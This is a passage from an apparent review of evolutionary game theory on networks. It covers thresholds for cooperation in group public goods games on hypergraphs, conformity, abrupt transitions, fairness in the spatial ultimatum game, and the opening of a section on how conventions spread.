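Cooperation dies out if r is below n and takes over if r is above n. The change is slow when r is close to n. With groups of three and r = 2.7, a population of 1,000 that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors takes about 130 rounds of updating to become almost uniform. With r = 2.97, it takes almost 1,400. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues note that real interactions may end long before a population settles.

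The simulations matched this equation closely when each player belonged to many groups. In sparse hypergraphs, with only about enough groups to connect everyone, cooperators survived at r/n below 1. Each of the 1,000 players in these hypergraphs belonged to an average of about seven groups. Some regions share few groups with the rest of the population, and clusters of cooperators can persist there. As the researchers added groups, the threshold rose towards r/n = 1.

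In the sparsest hypergraphs, larger groups had a lower threshold for r/n, the multiplier divided by group size, and Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that large groups are better at fostering cooperation there. But larger groups need a larger multiplier to reach the same r/n. To reach 0.9, a pair needs a multiplier of 1.8 and a group of five needs 4.5. If a project multiplies contributions by the same amount however many people join, larger groups still make cooperation harder.

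The simulations also included scale-free hypergraphs, in which a few people (hubs) belong to a very large number of groups. These hypergraphs had as many groups in total as the sparse uniform ones, but the threshold rose towards r/n = 1 as the number of groups per person became more unequal. A milder form of inequality did not change the threshold. Hubs connect regions that would otherwise be partly isolated, so defectors can reach the clusters of cooperators. Hubs also fill so many places that most groups draw on a smaller set of people, which has a similar effect to making the hypergraph denser.

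In earlier simulations of public goods games on ordinary scale-free networks, hubs helped cooperation. One likely reason the hypergraph results differ is that those simulations added up payoffs instead of averaging them. Averaging also removed most of the hubs' advantage in Wu and colleagues' pairwise simulations. Group sizes differ too, since a hub with 50 neighbours on an ordinary network is at the centre of one group of 51, while every group in these hypergraphs has the same size.

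### A threshold for cooperation in groups

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule b/c > k to groups. In its model, everyone belongs to k groups of n people, the population is large and selection is weak. Under death-birth updating, a person copies a groupmate with probability proportional to the groupmate's fitness and to the number of groups the two share.

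Instead of tracking pairs of neighbours, as pair approximation does, the hyperedge approximation tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs within a whole group. If x is the overall share of cooperators, the chance that another member of a cooperator's group cooperates is

(1 + hx) / (1 + h), with h = (n − 1)k − n.

The chance that a defector's groupmate cooperates is hx / (1 + h), where x is the share of cooperators in the population. As h grows, this chance and the corresponding chance for a cooperator both approach x, and the advantage of being a cooperator disappears. When each individual belongs to four groups of three, h is 5. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator's groupmates then cooperate 58% of the time and a defector's 42%.

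Besides one of these groups, each person belongs to three others, which contain six groupmates in total. On average, 3.5 of these six are cooperators if the person cooperates, and 2.5 if the person defects. The difference is exactly one for any n, k and x, as in the pairwise case.

Sheng and colleagues first apply this to a donation game for groups, in which a cooperator pays c in each group and gives b to every other member. The extra cooperator is worth b, and contributing to k groups costs kc, so selection favours cooperation if

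b/c > k.

In the condition b/c > k, k is the number of groups each individual belongs to, and the group size, n, does not appear. But b is the benefit to each recipient, so a cooperator has to create a total benefit of 5b in a group of six, compared with 2b in a group of three. This game is linear, and the pairwise rule gives the same condition. Each individual has k(n − 1) neighbours, and helping each one in effect has a cost of c/(n − 1), so the pairwise condition is b/[c/(n − 1)] > k(n − 1), which simplifies to b/c > k.

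The linear public goods game differs only in that contributors get part of their own contribution back. Contributing 1 has a net cost of 1 − r/n and gives r/n to each of the other members. Putting these into the rule gives r/n > k(1 − r/n), or

r > nk/(k + 1).

For groups of three, the multiplier r must exceed 3k/(k + 1), where k is the number of groups each person belongs to. If each person belongs to four groups, the threshold is 2.4, compared with 3 in a well-mixed population. The threshold never exceeds the group size n, however many groups people belong to, because at r = n a contributor gets the full contribution back and no dilemma remains.

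Sheng and colleagues also calculated thresholds for nonlinear games, which the pairwise method cannot handle. The first contribution adds r to the pot, and each further one adds δ times as much as the one before. If δ is below 1, further contributions are worth less and less, as when a fifth person joins a job for two. If δ is above 1, contributions reinforce one another. For groups of three, the threshold is

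r* = 36k²(2k − 1) / {(k + 1)[δ²(4k² + 3) + δ(8k² − 6) + 3(2k − 1)²]}.

| Groups per person (k) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 (linear) | δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.22 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 3.59 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Very many (well-mixed limit) | 4.24 | 3.00 | 2.18 |

The threshold changes with structure down each column and with the payoffs across each row. Going from very many groups to four lowers the threshold of the linear game by 20%. Raising δ from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold by 27% in the well-mixed limit, where structure has no effect.

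Sheng and colleagues checked the approximation with two million simulated invasions per data point. It was accurate on regular hypergraphs and on some hypergraphs where people belonged to different numbers of groups.

An exact method also exists for irregular hypergraphs. Sheng and others developed it in 2024 by extending the calculation with coalescing random walks to nonlinear games. It requires on the order of N^(n+1) equations for N people in groups of n, so 100 people in groups of three already need about 100 million. Sheng and colleagues describe the method as infeasible for groups of four or more.

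Calculations with this method compared purely pairwise play with play in which triangles also act as groups, on the 93 networks of six people that contain at least one triangle. Group play made cooperation easier on only six of these networks. But when a single link joined two copies of the same network, group play consistently made cooperation easier. A plausible reason is competition between the two communities, as with two linked stars.

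### Whom people copy within their groups

Under death-birth updating, people consider everyone in all their groups. Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, varied this. In their model, a person picks s of their k groups at random, consults q members of each, and copies one of these people with a probability proportional to fitness. Lin, Zhou and Fang define information diversity D as the chance that two of the people consulted come from different groups:

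D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

For the linear public goods game, they derive the threshold

r* = n(k − 1)/k + n/(kη), with η = 1 + k(n − 1) / [(1/D − 1)(k − 1)(n − 1) + 1].

If all the people consulted are from one group, D = 0 and η = 1. The table gives the results for someone who belongs to four groups of three.

| People consulted | Information diversity (D) | Threshold for r |
|---|---|---|
| Both other members of one group | 0 | 3.00 |
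| Both other members of two groups | 0.67 | 2.50 |
| Both other members of all four groups | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| One member from each of two or more groups | 1 | 2.33 |

Consulting everyone gives the same 2.4 as the hyperedge approximation. Consulting only one group removes the benefit of structure completely, because members of the same group play against each other, so a cooperator's contribution also benefits the defector competing with it to be copied. Members of different groups usually do not help each other directly, and neither do competitors two steps apart on an ordinary network.

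The threshold also rises when players consider their own payoffs. Lin and colleagues treat a player's own payoff as one more source of information, which changes D to (sq − q)/(sq + 1). Pairwise comparison then has D = 0 and a threshold of 3. This helps explain why the simulations by Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues were so close to the well-mixed result, since their players compared themselves only with members of a single group. Sparse hypergraphs still helped cooperators in those simulations, possibly because selection was not weak.

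In a snowdrift game for groups, how people copy others can determine whether network structure helps or harms cooperation. Lin and colleagues found that, in groups of four with low information diversity, the thresholds for cooperation were higher than in a population where every possible group of four plays. With high diversity, they could be lower.

More diverse information also helped in their simulations where people belonged to different numbers of groups or the groups varied in size. For example, when people consulted two members of each group, consulting two groups instead of one lowered the thresholds of three games by 11.6% to 14.0%. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, studied four other kinds of group-based copying in public goods games and also found that such copying can promote cooperation.

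### Conformity within groups

The number of group members who follow a strategy may also influence people, apart from what those members earn. Sheng and colleagues model this by giving a strategy a weight of j^(1 + λw) instead of j when j of the other members follow it, where w is the strength of selection. A positive λ represents conformity and a negative λ a preference for novelty.

On an ordinary network, λ has no effect because each link leads to only one person. In a group of three, if the other two members disagree, each strategy still has a weight of 1. If they agree and λ is positive, their shared strategy has a weight slightly above 2. Conformists therefore give more weight to groups whose other members all agree.

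When payoffs play no part, the chance that a newcomer's behaviour takes over a large population with groups of three is approximately

ρ ≈ 1/N − wλ(ln 2)(2k − 3) / [6(2k − 1)].

Conformity lowers this chance from 1% to about 0.92% when N = 100, k = 4, w = 0.01 and λ = 1. The effect is stronger when people belong to more groups. Newcomers are rarely in groups where everyone shares their behaviour, so giving extra weight to unanimous groups puts them at a disadvantage.

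Adding payoffs to the model gives a threshold for the group donation game with c = 1:

(b/c)* = k + λ(ln 2)(2k − 3) / [3(2k − 1)].

For k = 4, conformity with λ = 1 raises the threshold from 4 to 4.17, and a preference for novelty with λ = −1 lowers it to 3.83. In the linear public goods game, the same amount of conformity raises the threshold from 2.4 to 2.5. But conformity makes it equally hard for a lone defector to invade a population of cooperators, because it favours whichever behaviour is already common rather than defection in particular.

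### Groups with several members in common

Lin and colleagues cite recent work in which cooperation did better when groups shared several members. For linear games, this effect can be calculated with the theorem by Allen and colleagues. People who share two groups play with and copy each other twice as often as people who share one, which is equivalent to a link of weight 2 in the theorem.

Suppose that everyone belongs to two groups of four. If any two people share at most one group, everyone has six neighbours of equal weight, and cooperation in the group donation game requires b/c > 2. If the population instead consists of couples, with two couples in each group, everyone shares both groups with their partner and one group with each of four other people. In a large population, the threshold then falls to 1.5. For the public goods game, the required multiplier falls from 2.67 to 2.4.

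Overlap therefore helps in the same way as strong links do on ordinary networks, by making it more likely that help is returned.

### Groups of different sizes

Most people belong to groups of several sizes, and the return on a contribution may depend on size. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues assume that the multiplier in a group of n is αn^β, for constants α and β. If a share p_n of a person's groups have size n, the well-mixed threshold for α is

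α* = 1 / Σ p_n n^(β − 1).

Suppose half of everyone's groups are pairs, half are groups of five, and β = 2. Then α* = 1/3.5, or about 0.29, which makes the multiplier 1.14 in pairs and 7.14 in groups of five. A contributor loses 0.43 in each pair and gains 0.43 in each group of five, so the two cancel out.

People who could choose separately for each group would contribute only to the groups of five, but in the model each person cooperates either everywhere or nowhere. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) let strategies depend on group size. They found that this could raise cooperation above what is possible with a single strategy, and that nested groups, such as a pair within a larger team, played a crucial role.

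### Abrupt transitions

The thresholds for cooperation described so far apply to the multiplier or the benefit. Group games can also have a threshold for the share of people who cooperate at the start. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, found such a threshold in populations that play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and a related game in groups of three.

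In the following example, two cooperators in a pair earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns −0.1 and the defector earns 1.1. The table shows the payoffs for the groups of three.

| Other two members | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| One cooperates | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
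| Neither cooperates | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Cooperating pays in a group of three only if exactly one other member cooperates, as with a job that takes two people. In a pair, a cooperator always earns 0.1 less than a defector would. If a fraction f of all games have three players, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[1.2f x(1 − x) − 0.1],

apart from a constant that sets the speed. The product x(1 − x) appears inside the brackets because a player needs one cooperator and one defector as groupmates to gain from cooperating. It is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so cooperators can never do better than defectors unless 1.2f × 0.25 is above 0.1. This requires f to be above one third.

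| Share of games with three players (f) | Starting share needed | Long-run share of cooperators if the start is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None is enough | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 9% | 91% |

When f passes one third, the possible long-run share of cooperators jumps from 0% to 50%, so Civilini and colleagues call the transition explosive. Full defection remains stable at every f. At f = 0.5, a population that starts with 20% cooperators ends with none, while one that starts with 22% ends with 79%.

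Civilini and colleagues used payoffs with gains and losses five times as large as those in the example, which leaves the table's thresholds unchanged. They simulated 1,000 players on random hypergraphs, with each player in 20 games on average, and the results closely matched the well-mixed equation. The random structure therefore had little effect, and the abrupt transition came from the payoffs.

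This combination of full defection and a stable mixture requires a game with at least three players. In a two-player game, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors is a straight-line function of x, so it changes sign at most once. With three players, the gap can be curved and change sign twice, at the tipping point and again at the stable mixture. A tipping point alone can occur in a two-player game, as in the stag hunt. Some group games don't produce the combination, because the payoff gap in a linear public goods game is constant.

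Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, asked whether the curve requires three people to interact at once. In their model, each event involves at most two people, but some encounters leave a short-lived memory trace. Two cooperators who meet leave a trace that can later turn a defector into a cooperator. Other traces have the opposite effect. The density of the traces left by pairs of cooperators settles at x², which equals the chance that two random groupmates both cooperate.

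This pairwise model has the same stable states and tipping point as the group game. In simulations of up to 50,000 players, both models needed almost exactly the same initial share of cooperators to sustain cooperation. Villegas and Meloni conclude that the abrupt transition does not require group interactions. But in the pairwise model, the players' memory replaces the influence of the third person, so the result may not hold for pairwise games without memory.

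### Mixing snowdrift games and stag hunts

Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, mixed pairs and groups of three in the public goods game with the nonlinear factor δ. In a single group size n, the outcome in a well-mixed population depends on δ:

- If δ is below 1, contributors gain when they are rare and lose when they are common. Between r = n and r = n/δ^(n − 1), cooperators and defectors coexist, as in the snowdrift game.
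- If δ is above 1, contributing pays only if enough others contribute. Between r = n/δ^(n − 1) and r = n, full defection and full cooperation are both stable, as in the stag hunt.

With groups of three and δ = 1.5, for instance, full cooperation and full defection are both stable for multipliers from 1.33 to 3. The weak-selection threshold for a lone cooperator, 2.18, is within this range.

When a fraction f of games have three players and pairs and trios have factors δ₂ and δ₃, the equation is

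dx/dt = x(1 − x){(1 − f)[(r/2)(1 + (δ₂ − 1)x) − 1] + f[(r/3)(1 + (δ₃ − 1)x)² − 1]}.

If δ₂ and δ₃ are both below 1 or both above 1, mixing the two group sizes only moves the thresholds. But if one is below 1 and the other is above 1, full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can both be stable. This does not happen when all groups have the same size and the same δ.

When r = 2.1, δ₂ = 0.5 and δ₃ = 3, and 10% of games are in groups of three, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. In pairs, a player does slightly better by contributing when the partner does not contribute, so a few cooperators can always survive. In groups of three, contributing brings a large gain once others contribute. A population that starts below 60% cooperators settles at 9%, and one that starts above 60% ends with everyone cooperating. A population at 9% would therefore reach full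 cooperation only if someone raised the share above 60%.

### Structure and the starting position of cooperators

Llabrés and colleagues then tested the effect of structure with 2,400 players who belonged, on average, to six pairs and two groups of three. When every player belonged to exactly six pairs and two groups of three, the results stayed close to the predictions of the well-mixed equation. They attribute this to pairwise comparison, and Lin and colleagues' analysis also predicts that pairwise comparison would remove the benefit of structure.

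A lattice structure can make cooperation harder. Villegas and Meloni studied the snowdrift game on a triangular lattice, where a cooperator receives a positive payoff S when everyone else in the game defects. In a well-mixed population, cooperators survive whenever S is above 0. On the lattice, S had to be above 0.04 when people played in pairs and above 0.26 when they played in triangles. The triangle game also had different payoffs for mixed groups, so the gap between the thresholds can't be attributed to group size alone. Near the threshold, cooperation declined with the same exponents in both games.

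Scale-free hypergraphs helped cooperation in simulations by Llabrés and colleagues but not in those by Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues. Llabrés and colleagues found that the transition occurred at a lower r and that several mixtures of cooperators and defectors were sometimes stable. The most likely cause of the disagreement is that they add up payoffs while Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues average them, since this choice has a similar effect on ordinary networks. But the two studies also use different games and copying rules.

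Both the number and the position of the first cooperators mattered. When the 5% of players who belonged to the most groups began as cooperators, cooperation took over at a much lower r than when the 5% in the fewest groups did. Starting with the least connected players required a higher r than in a well-mixed population. Hubs helped most when the players with the most pairwise contacts also belonged to the most groups of three. The well-mixed equation contains only the share of cooperators, so it cannot predict these differences.

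### Evidence from people

Suri and Watts's experiment comes close to testing these models because each contribution benefited a group of six. Whether the groups were separate or overlapping made little difference. But the game was linear, so it could not be used to study the tipping points that nonlinear payoffs produce.

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues used data on real groups to estimate returns, not to observe cooperation. They treated each of 577,886 physics papers as a group made up of its authors, and assumed that scientists choose group sizes in proportion to the return per member. Under this assumption, the best size was three authors for *Physical Review Letters* and five for *Physical Review Applied*. The data do not show who did a fair share of the work on each paper, and authors may work in threes for reasons unrelated to the return on their effort.

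The review *Higher-order interactions shape collective human behaviour* (2025) identifies behavioural experiments as one new direction opened by research on group interactions. Experimenters could test the abrupt transition directly by keeping the groups the same and varying whether contributions reinforce one another, which makes the payoffs nonlinear. They could also vary the initial share of cooperators by having some players follow instructions. If the models are right, the initial share should have a lasting effect only when the payoffs are nonlinear.

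## Fairness in the ultimatum game on networks

People usually offer close to half of the money in the ultimatum game, but imitation in a well-mixed population leads to much less generous behaviour. In a simple model, every player has a fixed offer p and a smallest acceptable share q, and plays both roles with everyone else. A player with a lower q accepts at least as many offers, so it never earns less than a player with the same p and a higher q. As low thresholds spread, low offers are more likely to be accepted, and proposers who make them keep more of the money. Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000), in *The spatial ultimatum game*, found that selection in such a population leads to this unfair outcome, but that fairer divisions evolve when players deal only with their neighbours.

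Frequent copying errors can also raise offers, because they keep some responders demanding more, which makes very low offers risky. Wedgwood (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game*, simulated a well-mixed population of 100 players. The average offer was 8% when errors changed p and q by at most 0.0005, but 32% when errors could change p and q by up to 0.1. An average offer of about a third is therefore not enough to show that a network affected offers.

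### A fair cluster among selfish neighbours

Suppose selfish players offer 10% and accept 10% or more, while fair players offer 40% and refuse anything less. Each pair plays twice, once in each role.

| Pair | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 1 each |
| Two fair players | 1 each |
| A fair player and a selfish player | 0.6 for the fair player, 0.4 for the selfish player |

In the mixed pair, the fair player refuses the selfish player's offer, so the fair player forgoes 0.1 and the selfish player forgoes 0.9. Both earn less than they would with their own type, but the fair player earns more than the selfish player. In the donation game, by contrast, a cooperator always earns less than the defector it meets.

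A few fair players in a large well-mixed population earn about 0.6 per partner, while selfish players earn almost 1 because they rarely meet a fair player. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, two adjacent fair players each earn 1.6 in total. The selfish players next to them earn 1.4, and selfish players further away earn 2.

Now let each player keep its strategy or copy a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to payoff. Each fair player stays fair with probability 3.2/4.6, or 70%, and each selfish player next to the pair becomes fair with probability 1.6/5, or 32%. The expected number of fair players rises from 2 to 2.03.

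The same calculation for other offers shows that a fair pair tends to grow if the offer p is below 0.43. A longer cluster can grow with higher offers. The fair player at its edge stays fair with probability (4 − p)/5, and the selfish player just outside becomes fair with probability (2 − p)/5. If p is below one half, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the edge tends to advance. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, Page and colleagues derived a limit of 0.342 for a block of nine fair players. In Wedgwood's simulations on a lattice of 100 × 100 players, offers averaged 33%.

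### The number of neighbours and their links to one another

On a lattice, players have few neighbours, and on some lattices those neighbours are also linked to one another (clustering). Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007) separated the effects of these two features in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game*. They compared rings with random networks in which every player had the same number of neighbours. They also gradually rewired one into the other by swapping the ends of links, which kept each player's number of neighbours fixed. Offers fell as players had more neighbours. For a given number of neighbours, offers were higher on the ring and rose almost linearly with clustering.

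Clustering can help fair players spread by lowering the earnings of their selfish neighbours. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and two adjacent fair players offer 25%. On any such network, each fair player earns 1 from the other and 0.75 from each of three selfish neighbours, for a total of 3.25. On a large random network, the pair usually has six selfish neighbours, each of whom deals with one fair player and also earns 3.25. On a ring where everyone is linked to the nearest two people on each side, the pair has four selfish neighbours, and the two who deal with both fair players earn 2.5. A fair pair tends to grow on the ring if it offers less than about 29%, compared with about 15% on the random network.

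Wedgwood's simulations with four neighbours gave average offers of 29% on the ring and 10% on a random network. With eight neighbours, the ring's average was 24%, although Wedgwood cautions that some of these populations may not have settled.

Kuperman and Risau Gusman suggest that differences in social networks could explain why behaviour in the ultimatum game varies between societies. Average offers range from about 25 to 57% of the sum being split. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average was 26%, and responders accepted almost any offer. But they did not compare their model with the networks of any real society, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

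### How players copy, and whether p equals q

Offers on the same lattice can range from almost nothing to an even split. In *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*, Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011) varied the copying rule on a 40 × 40 lattice with four neighbours per player. Offers (p) and acceptance thresholds (q) evolved separately in one set of simulations and were forced to be equal in another. Copying errors, where present, changed each value by at most 0.001.

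| Copying rule | Average offer, p and q separate | Average offer, p = q |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best neighbour exactly | 18% | 32% |
| Imitate the best neighbour with small errors | 1.5% | 50% |
| The same, with random roles in every game | 34% | 50% |
| Sometimes copy a random better-paid neighbour exactly | 40% | 48% |
| The same, with small errors | 40% | 50% |

When players exactly imitated their most successful neighbour, clusters with different offers coexisted because none could spread into the others. Tiny imitation errors allowed clusters to spread, and offers gradually fell almost to zero. Random roles or a random choice of neighbour prevented this decline.

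Fairness can evolve without a network when each player's offer, p, equals the smallest offer they accept, q. When two such players with different offers meet, only the higher offer succeeds, because the player who made it refuses the lower one. That player keeps 1 − p, which is more than the partner gets as long as p is below one half. Offers therefore tend to rise towards 50% even in a well-mixed population. Some results depend on letting players choose any offer between 0 and 1. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) allowed only a limited set of offers in *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game* and found much more varied outcomes, which depended on the spatial patterns that formed.

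Researchers often justify setting p = q as empathy, since such players offer what they would accept. In most of Iranzo and colleagues' simulations where p and q could differ, q ended only about 0.02 below p. Something close to empathy can therefore evolve on a lattice, but offers were still lower than when the model required p = q.

### Hubs that can afford almost any offer

Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks*, compared random and scale-free networks of 10,000 players with an average of four links. They tested players with p = q, players with p = 1 − q, and players whose p and q could differ freely, where p is the share a player offers and q is the smallest share the player accepts. A player with p = 1 − q wants the same share in both roles, so someone who wants 60% offers 40% and refuses less than 60%.

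They also used two update rules. Under natural selection, players sometimes copied a random neighbour with a higher total payoff. Under the social penalty, newcomers with random strategies replaced the poorest player in the population and all its neighbours. A player who exploited its neighbours could therefore be replaced along with them. The table gives the most common offers.

| | Natural selection, random network | Natural selection, scale-free network | Social penalty, random network | Social penalty, scale-free network |
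|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = q | About 50% | About 50%, with a wide spread | Almost any offer | About 75% |
| p = 1 − q | About 50% | About 50%, with more high offers | Almost any offer | About 30% and nearly 100% |
| p and q separate | About 30% | About 30%, with a wide spread | Low and high offers | About 40% |

Under natural selection, hubs widened the range of offers without changing the most common one. Suppose a hub with 20 neighbours offers 70% and rejects anything lower, while everyone else offers 50%. The hub's neighbours accept its offers and it rejects theirs, so it earns 20 × 0.3 = 6. A neighbour with four other neighbours earns 4 + 0.7 = 4.7 and may copy the hub. Each neighbour who copies it raises the hub's income, which reaches 20 if they all do.

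A hub that offers only 30% gains even more at first, because it still accepts its neighbours' offers of 50%. Hubs can therefore spread either generous or selfish offers. In a single simulation, fewer strategies survived on a scale-free network than on a random one. The table shows a wide spread because it combines many simulations that ended with different offers.

Under the social penalty, the assumed relation between p and q determined whether hubs were generous. With p = q, players with few links offered about 75%, while hubs offered less than 20%. The neighbour rejected the hub's offer but the hub accepted the neighbour's, so the hub earned 0.75 from the two games and the neighbour 0.25. With p = 1 − q, hubs offered nearly everything and accepted nearly anything. A neighbour who offered 30% then earned about 1.7 from the two games and the hub about 0.3. Hubs could be this generous because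 small amounts from many partners kept them from being the poorest. Their generosity also protected them from losing their place along with a poor neighbour.

When the offer p and the acceptance threshold q could evolve separately, hubs offered about half and accepted as little as 20%. Players with few links offered less and demanded more. Many strategies were close to p = 1 − q under this rule, whereas under natural selection most thresholds were below the player's own offer.

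Eguíluz and Tessone (2009), in *Critical behavior in an evolutionary model of altruistic behavior with social structure*, used the same removal rule with p = q but found the opposite pattern among hubs. On their scale-free networks, the most common offer was about 50%, and players with high offers were more likely to survive if they were hubs. They ran their scale-free simulations for a million steps, while Sinatra and colleagues ran theirs for up to ten million. Populations settle slowly under this rule, so this difference may explain part of the disagreement. It remains unclear whether hubs are generous under the social penalty with p = q.

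### Letting poorly connected players propose

In these models, everyone proposes and responds equally often, but in practice employers and investors usually make the offers. *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* (Teixeira, Santos and colleagues, 2021) varies who proposes in a group version of the game. Each player forms a group with its neighbours, as in the public goods games on ordinary networks. One member proposes to share a fraction p equally among the other N − 1, and the offer succeeds if at least a fraction M of them accept.

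A member with k links becomes the proposer with probability proportional to e^(αk). If α = 0, all members are equally likely to propose. If α = −2, a member with two links is 55 times as likely to propose as one with four links, so the least connected member nearly always proposes. If α = 2, the most connected member nearly always does.

Offers and average payoffs were highest on scale-free networks when players with few links proposed. Because every successful proposal pays out the same total, the higher payoffs mean that groups rejected fewer proposals. When hubs proposed and only 10% of responders had to agree, hubs earned about five times as much per game as poorly connected players. Requiring 90% to agree reduced the ratio to about three. Stricter voting raised offers regardless of who proposed.

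Teixeira and colleagues explain the effect of roles with two linked hubs that each have many neighbours with no other links. Suppose each hub has 20 such neighbours, all of which have copied its strategy. If the neighbours propose and offer a fraction p, their hub earns about 20p, which is 8 when they offer 40% and 4 when they offer 20%. The poorer hub tends to copy the richer one, so the higher offer spreads. If the hubs propose, each earns about 20(1 − p) from the same groups, so the lower offer spreads.

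Choosing poorly connected proposers was beneficial, but choosing hubs was not always the worst option. In denser networks with lenient voting, choosing proposers at random led to lower offers than choosing hubs. Teixeira and colleagues also cite work by Deng and colleagues on a game in which responders cannot refuse. In that game, the effect of assigning roles by number of connections depended on how players updated their strategies. The explanation with two hubs also depends on players comparing total payoffs.

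### Paying people to be fair

An institution could also reward fair behaviour directly. *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2022) looks for the cheapest way to do this on scale-free networks of 2,000 players. Players could offer 10% or 60%, and could set either amount as the minimum they would accept. The researchers chose these values because high offers were close to their rarest under them without institutional support. A player who offers and demands 60% earns an average of 0.2 per game against someone who offers and accepts 10%, while the opponent earns 0.3. When the fair offer was 40%, the fair player earned more than the opponent.

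An outside investor adds a fixed bonus to the payoffs of eligible players. The investor can reward players who make high offers, players who make high demands, or only players who do both. The investor can also wait to give the bonus until fair behaviour becomes rare in the population or a neighbourhood, or reward only players with many or influential contacts.

When some players had more connections than others, the investor needed less information and could use looser eligibility rules. Targeting influential players reduced spending further if the investor settled for a lower level of fairness. Fairness in the model is the share of players who make high offers, so a policy can count as successful even if responders would accept much lower offers.

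### Fairness when contacts change

Earlier research on temporal networks mostly concerned cooperators and defectors. In *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks*, Wang, Fu and Wang (2024) applied a more general theory to an ultimatum game with a low offer l and a high offer h, both below one half. Contacts are redrawn at random in every round, so fair players cannot form lasting clusters. Players update their strategies by pairwise comparison under weak selection.

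In a well-mixed population, players who offer and accept l eventually take over. Wang, Fu and Wang derive a limit on l below which this strategy becomes unstable and only the fair strategy, which offers and demands h, is stable on its own. If everyone is equally active and has an average of d contacts per round, their condition simplifies to

l < 1/(d + 1).

The low offer must be below 25% with three contacts per round and below 10% with nine. Unequal activity lowers these limits. If 90% of players have an activity of 0.1 and 10% have 0.9, the limit with three contacts falls from 25% to about 19%.

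Suppose l is 10%, h is 40% and d is 3. A few fair players cannot spread directly among selfish ones. But players who offer 10% and refuse offers below 40% can, because they earn 0.9 from a selfish partner and leave that partner 0.1. Once these players are common, they reject one another's offers, and fair players replace them.

Pairwise comparison does not help cooperators on regular networks under weak selection, but it can help fair players in the ultimatum game because refusing an offer hurts a competitor. This benefit may disappear if proposers and responders do not compete with each other. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, put them in separate populations. Local interaction made no significant difference to fairness under weak selection but promoted it under strong selection.

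### An experiment with fixed neighbours

*Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* (Han, Cao and colleagues, 2018) tested the usual assumptions of these models with 321 students in Beijing. In nine groups, each student played with the same four neighbours on a ring. In two other groups, students had four random partners in each round. Everyone played both roles for 70 rounds, choosing an offer out of 100 and the smallest amount they would accept. The table compares the second half of this experiment with the last 30 rounds of an earlier one in which each person had only one role.

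| Roles and partners | Average offer | Average smallest acceptable amount |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles, fixed partners | 19.2 | 9.9 |
| Both roles, changing partners | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| One role, fixed partners | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| One role, changing partners | 41.8 | 33.7 |

Fixed neighbours raised offers by about six points when people both proposed and responded, but having only one role made a much larger difference. Han and colleagues suggest that people who only respond can increase their income only by demanding more, while people with both roles concentrate on what they offer.

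By the end, about half of the students' offers were the ones that would have earned them the most given their neighbours' thresholds in the previous round. For example, if four neighbours demand 0, 5, 10 and 40, the best offer is 10. The fourth neighbour refuses it, but it earns 3 × 90 = 270, while an offer of 40 earns 4 × 60 = 240. If the fourth neighbour demanded only 30, the best offer would be 30, which earns 4 × 70 = 280. The students did not mainly copy successful neighbours.

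Having fixed neighbours may have raised offers because responders could see what their neighbours usually offered. Some responders raised the minimum they would accept to match the lowest of these offers, which did not reduce their earnings as long as the offers stayed the same. In the models, people instead copy neighbours who earn more. Many of these models produce offers of 30 to 50% when everyone plays both roles, but the students who played both roles offered less than 20% in the second half of the experiment.

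## How conventions spread through a network

Cooperation and fairness are hard to sustain because individuals can often gain by abandoning them, but conventions are easier to keep. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches to the right is worse off. The hard part is agreeing on a convention in the first place, or replacing it when a better one comes along.

Most models of conventions also assume that people choose a best reply, the action with the highest payoff given what their neighbours are doing now, instead of copying neighbours who earn more.

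### How many neighbours it takes

Suppose people use either an old or a new messaging app, and each person has to use the same app with everyone. Two users of the new app earn a each from their contact, and two users of the old app earn b each. If they use different apps, the user of the new one earns c and the user of the old one earns d. When a share x of someone's neighbours use the new app, switching to it pays if

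ax + c(1 − x) ≥ dx + b(1 − x).

Solving for x gives the adoption threshold q:

x ≥ q, with q = (b − c) / [(a − d) + (b − c)].

If a = 3, b = 2 and mismatched apps are worth nothing, q is 2/5, or 40%. Someone with four neighbours then switches once two of them have switched.

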